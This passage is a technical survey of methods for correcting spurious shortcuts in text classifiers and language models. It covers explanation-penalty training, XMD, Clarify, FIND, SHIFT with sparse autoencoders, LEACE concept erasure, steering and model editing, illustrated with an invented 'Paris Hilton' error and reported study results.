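The evidence for CAIPI is modest. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that Teso and Kersting tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per word, using simulated feedback instead of human reviewers. The simulation treated 20% of the input words as relevant. Real reviewers would miss some irrelevant words and mark some useful ones as irrelevant.

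HILDIF, by Zylberajch and colleagues (2021), collects feedback on training examples instead of words. It applies to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models for this task often rely on the sentences' structure, so crossing out a word may not help. HILDIF uses influence functions to find the training examples that most affected a prediction, and people score how relevant each one is. The researchers then use those scores to create additional training examples and retrain the model.

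For the Hilton error, an expert might see an influential sentence that calls Paris Hilton "heiress to the Hilton chain" and mark it as irrelevant to who runs the company. This would be easier than explaining which word was at fault. But the participants in the HILDIF study knew machine learning or language processing, so the method might work less well with ordinary users.

Changing the data works with any model, and developers can repeat the process, fixing the worst errors first. But according to the review, fixes that improve individual predictions can add up to a worse model overall.

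### Adding a penalty to the training loss

The developer can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For one training example, their loss is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- The first term is the ordinary loss. Here yₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability that the model gives answer k. The loss is small when the right answer has a high probability.
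- The second term is the explanation penalty. The derivative measures how strongly input xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, affects the model's log probabilities. Aᵢ is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked words incur no penalty.
- The third term discourages large weights θⱼ, which helps the model to generalise.
- The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third terms count.

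A toy model answers "Who runs the Hilton chain?" with either "Paris Hilton" or the chief executive's name. It adds up one weight per word and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. In this invented example, "chain" has a weight of 1.7 towards "Paris Hilton" and the other words add up to −0.8. The total of 0.9 gives "Paris Hilton" a probability of 0.71 and the right answer 0.29, so the ordinary loss is −log 0.29, or 1.24.

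The expert has marked only "chain". With two answers, the derivative for a word is its weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of "Paris Hilton". For "chain" this is 1.7 × (−0.42), or about −0.714, and its square is 0.51. If λ₁ is 0.5, the penalty adds 0.26, and the loss without the third term is 1.50. If training lowers the weight of "chain" to 0.2, the probability of "Paris Hilton" falls to 0.35, the penalty almost disappears, and the loss drops to 0.44.

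Later methods replace the mask Aᵢ with a target t, the attribution score a person wants a word to have. If the word's actual score is φ, the penalty is (φ − t)². A target of 0 trains the model to ignore the word, while a target of 1 trains it to rely on the word more, which the original penalty could not do.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied such a penalty to BERT, an early pre-trained language model used mostly to classify text. Their hate-speech classifiers had learned to flag sentences that merely mentioned a group, such as Muslims. Penalising the attribution scores of group names reduced these false alarms on text from other sources, without making the classifiers worse on the kind of text they were trained on. The problem resembles the Hilton one, because a group's name is often essential to a sentence's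 meaning but is not evidence of hatred.

### XMD, from explanation to release

A penalty is useful in practice only if people can see the explanations, comment on them and get a corrected model back. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source tool that lets users do this for text classifiers.

The developer first supplies a trained classifier and its training data. XMD computes a gradient-based attribution score for each word in each example and shows the scores on a web page in either of two views. One view highlights the important words in a single sentence. The other lists words by their average importance across all the examples that contain them, and clicking a word shows those examples.

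The user clicks on a word and chooses "remove" or "add", which sets its target to 0 or 1. In the researchers' example, a classifier correctly labels a sentence as hateful but gives the word "muslims" a score of 0.75. After the user removes the word, its target is 0, so the squared penalty is 0.75², or about 0.56. XMD also offers an absolute penalty, which would be 0.75. In the sentence view, XMD shows only examples the model classified correctly. If the prediction were wrong, the user's feedback would be about the true label, while the scores would explain the predicted one.

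XMD then retrains the classifier on the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty. The developer can download the retrained model and use it in an application. In the list view, removing a word sets its target to 0 in every example that contains it. That would be too broad for "chain" in the Hilton case, because the word is good evidence in a question about whether Hilton is a hotel chain.

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues tested the sentence view on sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is favourable. They trained the classifier on the SST dataset and tested it on SST and three other datasets. The only baseline was the same model without a penalty. The table gives the accuracy.

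| Training | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Squared penalty | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| Absolute penalty | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 18%" on unfamiliar data, but none of its accuracy figures show a gain that large. The largest gain is on film reviews, where accuracy rises from 82.0% to 94.5%, an increase of 12.5 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. This is still a big improvement, since it eliminates more than two-thirds of the errors on that dataset.

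The results on hate speech are much weaker. The researchers used the list view to remove group names, and tried each penalty on correct predictions only, incorrect predictions only, and all predictions. Across three unfamiliar datasets, accuracy rose in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell in 8, and no setting improved accuracy on all three. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.3%.

The feedback in these accuracy tests came from existing data instead of users' clicks. The researchers used human annotations of important words for sentiment and a ready-made list of group names for hate speech. They tested the interface separately with two graduate students, who annotated 50 sentences. The students took about 60 seconds per sentence with XMD and 110 seconds when marking important words from scratch. So XMD seems to save time, but the study doesn't show how much a model improves when ordinary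 users supply the clicks.

### Rules that single words cannot express

Marking single words does not help when a model reads "Paris Hilton" as a woman's name in "When did the Paris Hilton open?", because both words are relevant and the mistake is in reading them together. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed a way to train a model on rules about combinations of words.

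The process starts with a classifier and unlabelled text from the setting where the classifier will be used. An annotator labels a sentence, looks at the attribution scores and, if something seems wrong, describes the pattern and how the scores should change. For the Hilton question, the annotator might write: "X is 'Paris'. Y is 'Hilton'. 'The' is immediately before X. The interaction between X and Y should decrease." A parser converts this description into a logical rule, using a list that maps 301 common expressions to 83 operations.

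The program then searches the unlabelled text for other sentences that fit the rule. Strict matching requires the same words or words of the same type, while soft matching also accepts synonyms. Each match gets the annotator's label and the requested change in scores, so one explanation can supply many training examples.

An interaction score measures how much one word's importance depends on another:

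ϕ(p, q) = φ(p) − φ₋q(p)

Here φ(p) is the importance of p in the full sentence, and φ₋q(p) is its importance after the program masks q. Consider the earlier invented probabilities for the celebrity's year of birth: 0.9 for the full question, 0.1 without "Paris", and 0 without "Hilton" or without both words. If importance is the drop in probability when a word is removed, "Hilton" has an importance of 0.9 with "Paris" present and 0.1 without it. The interaction is 0.8, and a target of 0 gives a penalty of 0.64. Training can therefore discourage reliance on the combination without training the model to ignore either name.

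Yao and colleagues tested this by adapting hate-speech classifiers from one source of posts to another. In one test, three computer science students spent 80 minutes labelling 212 posts and writing 34 explanations. Soft matching extended the explanations to 370 posts, but only 69% of those posts were labelled correctly. A version of BERT improved its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hate speech and false alarms, from 31.4 to 46.1 out of 100. The score was at most 43.3 when the same time was spent on ordinary labels, and 52.5 when the model was trained on all the available labels.

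Most of this gain came from the new labels, not the penalty. The penalty alone raised the score only to 37.5. In a test with a smaller BERT and a different source of posts, the method scored 50.0 with the penalty switched off and 51.1 at its best setting. The penalty did more to reduce bias, which matters more when correcting a spurious correlation.

### Describing a failure in a sentence

Writing rules takes some expertise, and even weights and scores confuse people without technical training. In a pilot study reported in *InterFair* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022), five participants without this training did not see how marking words as "high" or "low" would reduce gender bias in a program that guessed professions from biographies. They preferred to write remarks like "A person's name is unrelated to their profession." Five other participants, who had taken a relevant course, had no trouble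 with the marks.

Such remarks have to be translated into targets. InterFair used GPT-3 for this, given 20 examples, and it translated 83.8% of simple remarks correctly but only 60.1% of those about three or more separate parts of the text. These figures are several years old, and current models would probably do better. InterFair applies the feedback to one answer without saving it or changing the model's weights, so a user may have to make the same correction repeatedly, which retraining avoids.

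*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used people's descriptions to retrain a model, without requiring attribution scores or a theory of how the model works. The researchers tested the system only on image classifiers, so the results are not evidence that it would correct a language model.

Clarify shows a user images from one class, with the model's correct predictions on the left and its mistakes on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." If the model recognises blue squares but not red ones, the user might write "red". Another model scores how well each image matches the description. Clarify splits the images at a threshold score and shows how well this separates the mistakes from the correct predictions. The user can then revise the description.

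The system splits the training images in the same way and retrains the classifier to minimise

max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L(D₁) and L(D₂) are the average losses on images that match the description and images that don't. Suppose 95% of the images have an average loss of 0.2 and the remaining 5% have a loss of 1.4. The overall average is only 0.26, so ordinary training has little reason to improve on the small group. The maximum is 1.4, so Clarify concentrates on that group until its loss is no longer the larger one.

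In the user study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, one of birds and one of celebrity faces. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of examples where the model does worst. In the bird dataset, one subgroup was waterbirds photographed on land.

| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Faces, worst group | Faces, average |
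|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over users | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

The improvement for faces is impressive for under three minutes' work. For birds, the typical user gained about six points in worst-group accuracy but lost 12 points in average accuracy, a trade many operators would reject. The figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each user's best description by worst-group accuracy, which a developer without subgroup labels could not do.

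Lee, Lam and colleagues also used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 patterns of error. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised the average accuracy on these difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The model still got most of the difficult images wrong.

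A version for text could ask users to complete the sentence "The assistant is often wrong on questions that mention ___". If someone wrote "the Hilton chain", the developer could give such questions more weight in training without having to decide which word caused the errors. But reweighting only works if the training data already contain such questions with correct answers, so the developer would probably have to write some first.

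### Whether the shortcut can survive

A model trained with an explanation penalty might produce better explanations without giving up the shortcut. In the toy Hilton model, if every training question that contains "chain" also contains "Hilton", training can move the weight of 1.7 from "chain" to "Hilton". The penalty drops to zero because nobody marked "Hilton", but the total is still 0.9 and the model still answers "Paris Hilton" with probability 0.71. The correction would also spread the error to "the Hilton corporation", raising the probability of "Paris Hilton" there from 0.31 to 0.71.

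The ordinary loss does not prevent this, since it is the same before and after the move. Counterexamples do, because moving the weight to "Hilton" increases the loss on any training questions about "the Hilton corporation" that are labeled with the right answer. The penalty and the counterexamples are therefore better used together.

Another gap in the original penalty is that it vanishes when the two answers are equally likely, however large the weight of "chain" is. In that case p is 0.5, so the factor (1 − 2p) is zero. Training for the right answer normally moves the model away from this point.

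Experiments by Yao and colleagues offer some evidence on whether real models keep the shortcut. The researchers tested their classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, that mention various groups. They added up how far each group's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate, so a lower total means less bias. Because the total is calculated from the model's outputs, a model can't improve its score just by changing its explanations.

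| Model and original data | Before | Penalty alone | Penalty and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, HatEval | 124.3 | 55.5 | 15.3 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront | 17.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval | 61.6 | 15.9 | 97.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront | 43.8 | 36.7 | 77.5 |
| BERT-Base, HatEval | 115.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| BERT-Base, Stormfront | 16.0 | 12.6 | 34.6 |

The penalty alone reduced bias in all six cases, which suggests that it did more than rearrange the explanations. In three cases, however, the complete method made the model more biased, even though it improved accuracy on the new posts. The labels seem to be responsible, perhaps because the matched posts were all labelled hateful and many mentioned groups.

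The same feedback also raised or lowered bias depending on how Yao and colleagues computed the explanation. The figures for BERT-Base come from a method that removes a phrase and measures the effect while varying the words around it. When the researchers instead penalised scores from integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank sentence and the real one, bias rose from 115.6 to 129.5 on the HatEval model and fell from 16.0 to 12.8 on the Stormfront model. They report no margin of error for bias, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

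*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich et al., 2023) argues for revising a model through several explanation methods at once. This should make shortcuts harder to miss, because one method may reveal a shortcut that another does not. All the methods could still miss the same shortcut.

A model can still learn the wrong associations from more detailed annotation. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on labels for individual phrases, such as "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The models still had difficulty separating the meaning of the labels from the surrounding words.

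A lower score for "chain" is therefore not proof of a correction, because training optimised that score directly. A swap test is a more independent check. In the toy model, asking about "the Hilton corporation" would show that the shortcut had moved.

### How far the studies reach

Most of the evidence comes from models very different from a chat assistant. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tabulated, ten used naive Bayes, logistic regression or a support vector machine, all simple classifiers that treat a text as a collection of words. Three used small neural networks, and only Yao and colleagues and the HILDIF researchers used pre-trained language models. Twelve dealt only with text classification. Four simulated the people giving feedback, and all 15 used English.

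Many of the faults were also easy to fix. The review cites criticism that simple preprocessing, such as removing punctuation or hiding names, could have eliminated some of them without any feedback. No study had tested which kind of update worked best for which task or model, and the reviewers had not seen the approach widely deployed.

XMD and Clarify came later and are more complete tools, but both are designed to correct classifiers. Kennedy and colleagues suggested extending their penalty to GPT-2, and Yao and colleagues left language generation for future work. Published work on generative models since then has mostly used explanations in other ways.

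*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained Mistral, a generative model, to rate how natural texts are, with and without explanations in the training examples. For the two training sets with complete comparisons, adding explanations reduced the average error on 10 of 14 tests and increased it on 4. This suggests that written explanations can help, but these accompanied the training examples and did not correct the model's own reasons.

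*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) comes closer to using feedback on an explanation. Its method shows a model its own answer, its written explanation and a comment on that explanation, then prompts it to write a better explanation. The answer and the model's weights stay the same, so an assistant could explain more carefully why it had named Paris Hilton and still name her the next time.

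### When the answer is free text

A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, so "chain" has one score for each. An assistant writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own explanation. Suppose the assistant starts with "Paris" with probability 0.7, then adds "Hilton" with probability 0.99. "Chain" might strongly affect the first word but hardly affect the second, because "Hilton" is almost certain after "Paris". A developer who penalised only the explanation of "Hilton" would miss the error.

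It makes more sense to apply the penalty where the right and wrong answers diverge. The developer could compare the two complete answers using

m = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

and penalise the effect of "chain" on m. This turns the problem back into a choice between two outputs, so the existing penalties should apply. It is a natural extension of the methods above, but the studies described here did not test it. It would also cover only the wording that the developer chose. The assistant could avoid the penalty by answering "the founder's great-granddaughter", which makes the same false claim without using her name.

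A penalty also doesn't supply missing knowledge. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that removing something a model has learned is easier than adding something new. Telling the assistant to ignore "chain" won't teach it the chief executive's name, so it might replace Paris Hilton with another wrong person. The developer also needs training examples with the right answer.

Computing the penalty slows training. In Yao and colleagues' classifier experiments, one iteration took about 50 seconds with the penalty and 30 without. A long answer has many more tokens to explain, but penalising a single comparison such as m would limit the extra computation. The developer also needs access to the model's weights, but a customer of a fine-tuning service can usually supply only examples.

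Counterexamples are therefore the more practical starting point for a generative assistant. The developer could write questions about who "runs", "heads" and "manages" the chain, the company and the corporation, each with the correct answer. The training set should also include the facts that the correction specification protects. Otherwise the assistant could learn to answer any question about Hilton with the name of its chief executive.

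## Switching off internal features that people judge irrelevant

When a developer retrains a model with a penalty or counterexamples, the training procedure determines which weights change, and the model can start relying on another word as a shortcut. The developer can instead look for the internal feature that the shortcut depends on and disconnect it. People then judge what the model has learned to detect instead of commenting on single predictions.

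### Word clouds of learned features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked crowdworkers to judge the features of small text classifiers. Each classifier turned a text into 30 numbers, one per feature, and a final layer weighted these numbers to choose a class. Each feature responded to phrases of two to four words. The researchers displayed the training phrases that activated a feature as a word cloud, with the phrases that activated it most in the largest type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

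In the debugging experiments, ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority disagreed with the way the final layer used the feature, the researchers disabled it. The classifier's output is

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f holds the 30 feature values, W the final layer's weights and b a constant for each class. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature's effect on every class. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data with Q fixed, so a disabled feature could not regain its influence, but another feature that detected the same shortcut could still affect predictions.

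The first experiment tested whether people could tell good features from bad ones. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the F1 score from 73.2 to 67.6 out of 100. Disabling the ten lowest-rated features raised it to 74.3, but that gain is well within the variation between training runs. On product descriptions drawn from reviews, disabling the lowest-rated features slightly reduced the score. So the workers' judgements were informative, but removing weak features helps little when the classifier has no particular fault.

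### Obvious faults and mixed features

Two further experiments dealt with gender bias. One classifier decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and another detected abusive language. The table shows the gap between the error rate for texts about men and the overall error rate, plus the same gap for texts about women, so lower is better.

| Task and type of error | Original | Crowd's choices | One annotator's stricter choices |
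|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse, false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Abusive language, false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive language, false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |

The crowd reduced the bias in the occupation classifier but made the abuse detector worse. The problem came from features that mixed a useful pattern with a harmful one. Phrases such as "she supervises nursing students" suggest an occupation, so most workers called the feature that detects them relevant, although it also detects gender. The researchers therefore asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This worked better but reduced performance more. In the abuse detector, it removed 18 of the 30 features on average, and the F1 score fell from 78.3 to 74.3.

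Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite FIND as working better for gender bias in abuse detection than for less obvious faults, which they think can be missed in a summary of a whole model. The abuse detector is an awkward example because its bias fell only under the stricter rule.

The experiments on unfamiliar text support the claim better. One classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and its word clouds for atheism were full of names such as Keith and Gregg. The researchers disabled about 14 of its 30 features based on workers' answers. The F1 score rose from 73.1 to 79.9 on websites about the two subjects but fell from 85.3 to 82.8 on the original kind of post.

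A classifier trained on clothing reviews had subtler faults. One feature responded to "my ... year old", a phrase common in favourable reviews because parents write that their child loves the product. Disabling six features raised the F1 score on music reviews only from 69.5 to 70.1. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that most of this classifier's features were already relevant, so the gain may be small because there was little to fix rather than because people missed faults.

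The method doesn't scale easily. BERT's base version has 768 features before its final layer, so collecting ten answers per word cloud would take 7,680 answers. Word clouds also worked less well for another type of network, where disabling the middle-ranked features for restaurant reviews hurt performance more than disabling the top-ranked ones, perhaps because the clouds didn't accurately show what the features did.

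### Finding features in a language model

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the problem of mixed features worse. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders to obtain features that people could judge. Their method, SHIFT, starts by rewriting an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

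Each v is a direction, each f measures how active that direction is, and b is a constant. ε is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to capture. The researchers allowed 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in the activation. The remainder accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and people inspecting the features would miss a shortcut hidden there.

SHIFT then estimates how much each feature affects the output. If m is a measure of the output and a is a feature's activation, the exact effect of switching the feature off is

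effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(original)

Computing this for every feature would mean running the model once for each. A faster estimate multiplies the activation by the slope of m:

effect ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

In the Hilton case, m could be the log probability of "Paris Hilton" minus that of the right answer. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.6 (both invented), switching it off should lower m by about 1.2, which divides the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by about 3.3. The slope can change as the activation falls to zero, so Marks and colleagues measured it at ten points along the way. This takes longer but is noticeably more accurate in the model's earliest layers.

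For each influential feature, a person then reads the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change when the feature is switched off. The developer switches off the features that the person judges irrelevant and, if necessary, retrains the classifier that uses the activations.

### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT under deliberately difficult conditions. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the training labels showed that profession was the intended target.

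They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the features they switched off responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. One of those they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal.

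| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
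| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used none. Retraining on the original biased biographies still helped, presumably because most of the information about gender was no longer available. The researchers could not interpret neurons well enough to judge their relevance, and switching off neurons chosen with the help of balanced data was far less effective than SHIFT.

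The weak point is the human judgement. Marks and colleagues did the inspection of features themselves, knowing that gender was the planted signal. They present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody has identified beforehand, but this test doesn't show that someone unaware of the signal would have made the same 55 choices. FIND's crowdworkers had explicit instructions about gender and still kept many gendered features. The SHIFT test also covers only one dataset, two professions and a model with 70 million weights.

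### Removing a direction from an activation

A developer who knows which direction to remove does not need an autoencoder. If v is a direction of length 1, the simplest formula is

x′ = x − (v · x)v

The product v · x measures how far the activation x points along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from x. Suppose a model uses three numbers, for "Hilton", "person" and "company", and represents the celebrity as (3, 2, 0) and the hotel company as (3, 0, 2). Removing the "Hilton" direction, (1, 0, 0), leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). These still distinguish the person from the company but no longer show that either is called Hilton.

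Concept-erasure methods find what to remove from labelled examples, such as biographies marked by gender. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of that name with a mathematical guarantee. After the change, no linear classifier, meaning one that only adds up weighted numbers, can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this is true exactly when every group has the same average activation. Among the linear changes that achieve this, LEACE alters the activations least on average. Its formula is

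r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction.

The researchers applied the method to BERT's representations of biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the altered representations, the gap rose to 0.158, which erased about two-thirds of the improvement.

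This does not contradict the guarantee, which concerns each gender's average across all occupations. In an invented example, 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are surgeons. Along some direction, female nurses average 1 and female surgeons −4, while male nurses average 4 and male surgeons −1. Both genders then average 0 overall, as LEACE requires, but male nurses still average 4 and female nurses 1, so a classifier can still treat them differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes the global guarantee from a stricter condition that applies within each class of the task.

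The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and a language model is highly nonlinear. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

Successful erasure can also do harm. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions had no visible effect, so the model's predictions evidently depended on this information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that must also preserve the activations' correlation with the task's labels. This protects only one chosen task out of the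 thousands an assistant performs.

In the Hilton case, it would be a mistake to collect texts about the celebrity and texts about the company and erase the difference between the two sets, because the model needs that difference to tell the celebrity from the company.

### Steering towards the right subject

Activation steering adds a direction instead of removing it:

x′ = x + αv

The developer chooses α, which is positive to strengthen a feature and negative to weaken it. Ferrando and colleagues used this technique to strengthen Gemma's "known entity" and "unknown entity" features. For a question about who runs the Hilton chain, a developer could steer the model towards "company" without suppressing what it knows about the celebrity. But the software would have to recognise such questions, because the same steering could make the assistant describe the celebrity as a business on other questions.

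The evidence on steering with sparse autoencoders is mixed. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple methods worked better than sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this result. They used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The earlier poor results may therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong features. Neither result shows that steering can correct a fact, since a model can write about a chosen concept and still get the facts wrong.

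### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. They used 113 datasets to train probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the activations directly. The researchers then tested whether adding the autoencoder probes would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds.

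On average, autoencoder probes brought no improvement, whether data were plentiful, examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. The result for differing texts is the most relevant to spurious correlations, because people had hoped that readable features would make probes less likely to learn shortcuts.

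The researchers also tried a method similar to SHIFT on three tasks where these probes performed poorly on unfamiliar text. One language model described the eight main features in each probe, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top feature improved the score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the third task, recognising politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features, so a description can make a feature look irrelevant even when the task depends on it.

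Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find spurious correlations in datasets, but simpler methods found them too. In an online post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way once they built a strong enough baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience when it tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

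The autoencoders did help the team with debugging, by showing that the harmful and harmless requests came from datasets with different formatting. The datasets differed, for example, in whether requests ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned such differences instead of harmfulness. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the problem another way with more time, but they still recommend autoencoders for exploring failures that nobody understands.

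These results only partly undermine SHIFT, because a probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, and SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has such examples or knows what to label. For a fault that the developer already suspects, however, a simple probe takes less work and is probably at least as good. The Hilton confusion is such a fault, since anyone can write and label sentences about the celebrity and the company.

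### A faulty feature or a wrong choice

Almost any feature that contributes to the Hilton error will also contribute to correct answers. A classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors has only one task, so people can judge gender irrelevant. But an assistant answers questions about celebrities, families and hotels, and every fact about Paris Hilton is relevant to some of them.

The developer can test whether a feature is at fault by switching it off and asking the model other questions as well. The figures below are invented. The first row continues the earlier example, in which an assistant with retrieval off named Paris Hilton in 71% of its answers.

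| Feature switched off | Names her as head of the chain | Right about her family | Right about the company's hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 95% | 93% |
| "Hilton", for both the woman and the company | 4% | 22% | 31% |
| Paris Hilton, the celebrity | 6% | 35% | 92% |
| Celebrity gossip, triggered by "chain" | 12% | 94% | 92% |

The gossip feature counts as faulty here because it should not respond to "chain" in a question about management, and the assistant works almost as well without it. The developer would still need to check the assistant's answers to questions about other celebrities before leaving the feature off.

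The other two features are valid. Switching either one off suppresses the wrong answer only by removing knowledge that the assistant needs for other questions. If every switch that works has this side effect, the error comes from how the model chooses between the celebrity and the company. FIND's mixed features presented the same problem, and the stricter annotator accepted the loss. That may be acceptable in a two-class detector, but not in an assistant that people ask about both subjects.

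Comparing two similar texts can help locate the wrong choice. Marks and colleagues also estimate a feature's effect by replacing its value with its value from a similar text, instead of setting it to zero. The developer could compare "Who runs the Hilton chain?" with "Who runs the Hilton corporation?", which produced the error much less often in the earlier example. The general "Hilton" feature should be about equally active in both questions, so replacing its value would change little. Features that respond differently to "chain" and "corporation" would stand out, and people who know the subject could judge those.

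If the comparison shows a feature that wrongly favours the celebrity, the developer can weaken it only for questions about company management. If it shows only valid features that compete, training on counterexamples is better because it can teach the model which subject fits which question. A developer who wants to change just one stored answer can edit the weights that produce it.

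## Editing a stored fact in the model's weights

Model editing is meant to alter one fact or behaviour through a targeted change to a trained model's weights. The best-known editing methods calculate the change with a formula instead of training the model until its answers improve. They are designed for models that correctly identify the subject of a question but have stored a false or outdated answer. In the Hilton case, the model may be identifying the wrong subject, which is much harder to fix with an edit.

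### A lookup table inside a layer

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately after the attention heads have moved information between tokens. The block's first weights turn a token's representation x into a key k, a list of several thousand numbers. Its second weights, W, turn the key into a value v, which the model adds to the representation:

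k = σ(W_in x) and v = Wk

Here σ is a simple function that suppresses negative numbers. Editors treat W as a lookup table where the key identifies a subject, such as the hotel company, and the value holds the information stored about that subject. But W has no separate row for each subject, so changing one value usually changes others a little.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this view on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name in each, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward blocks contributed up to 6.6 points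 and attention 1.6.

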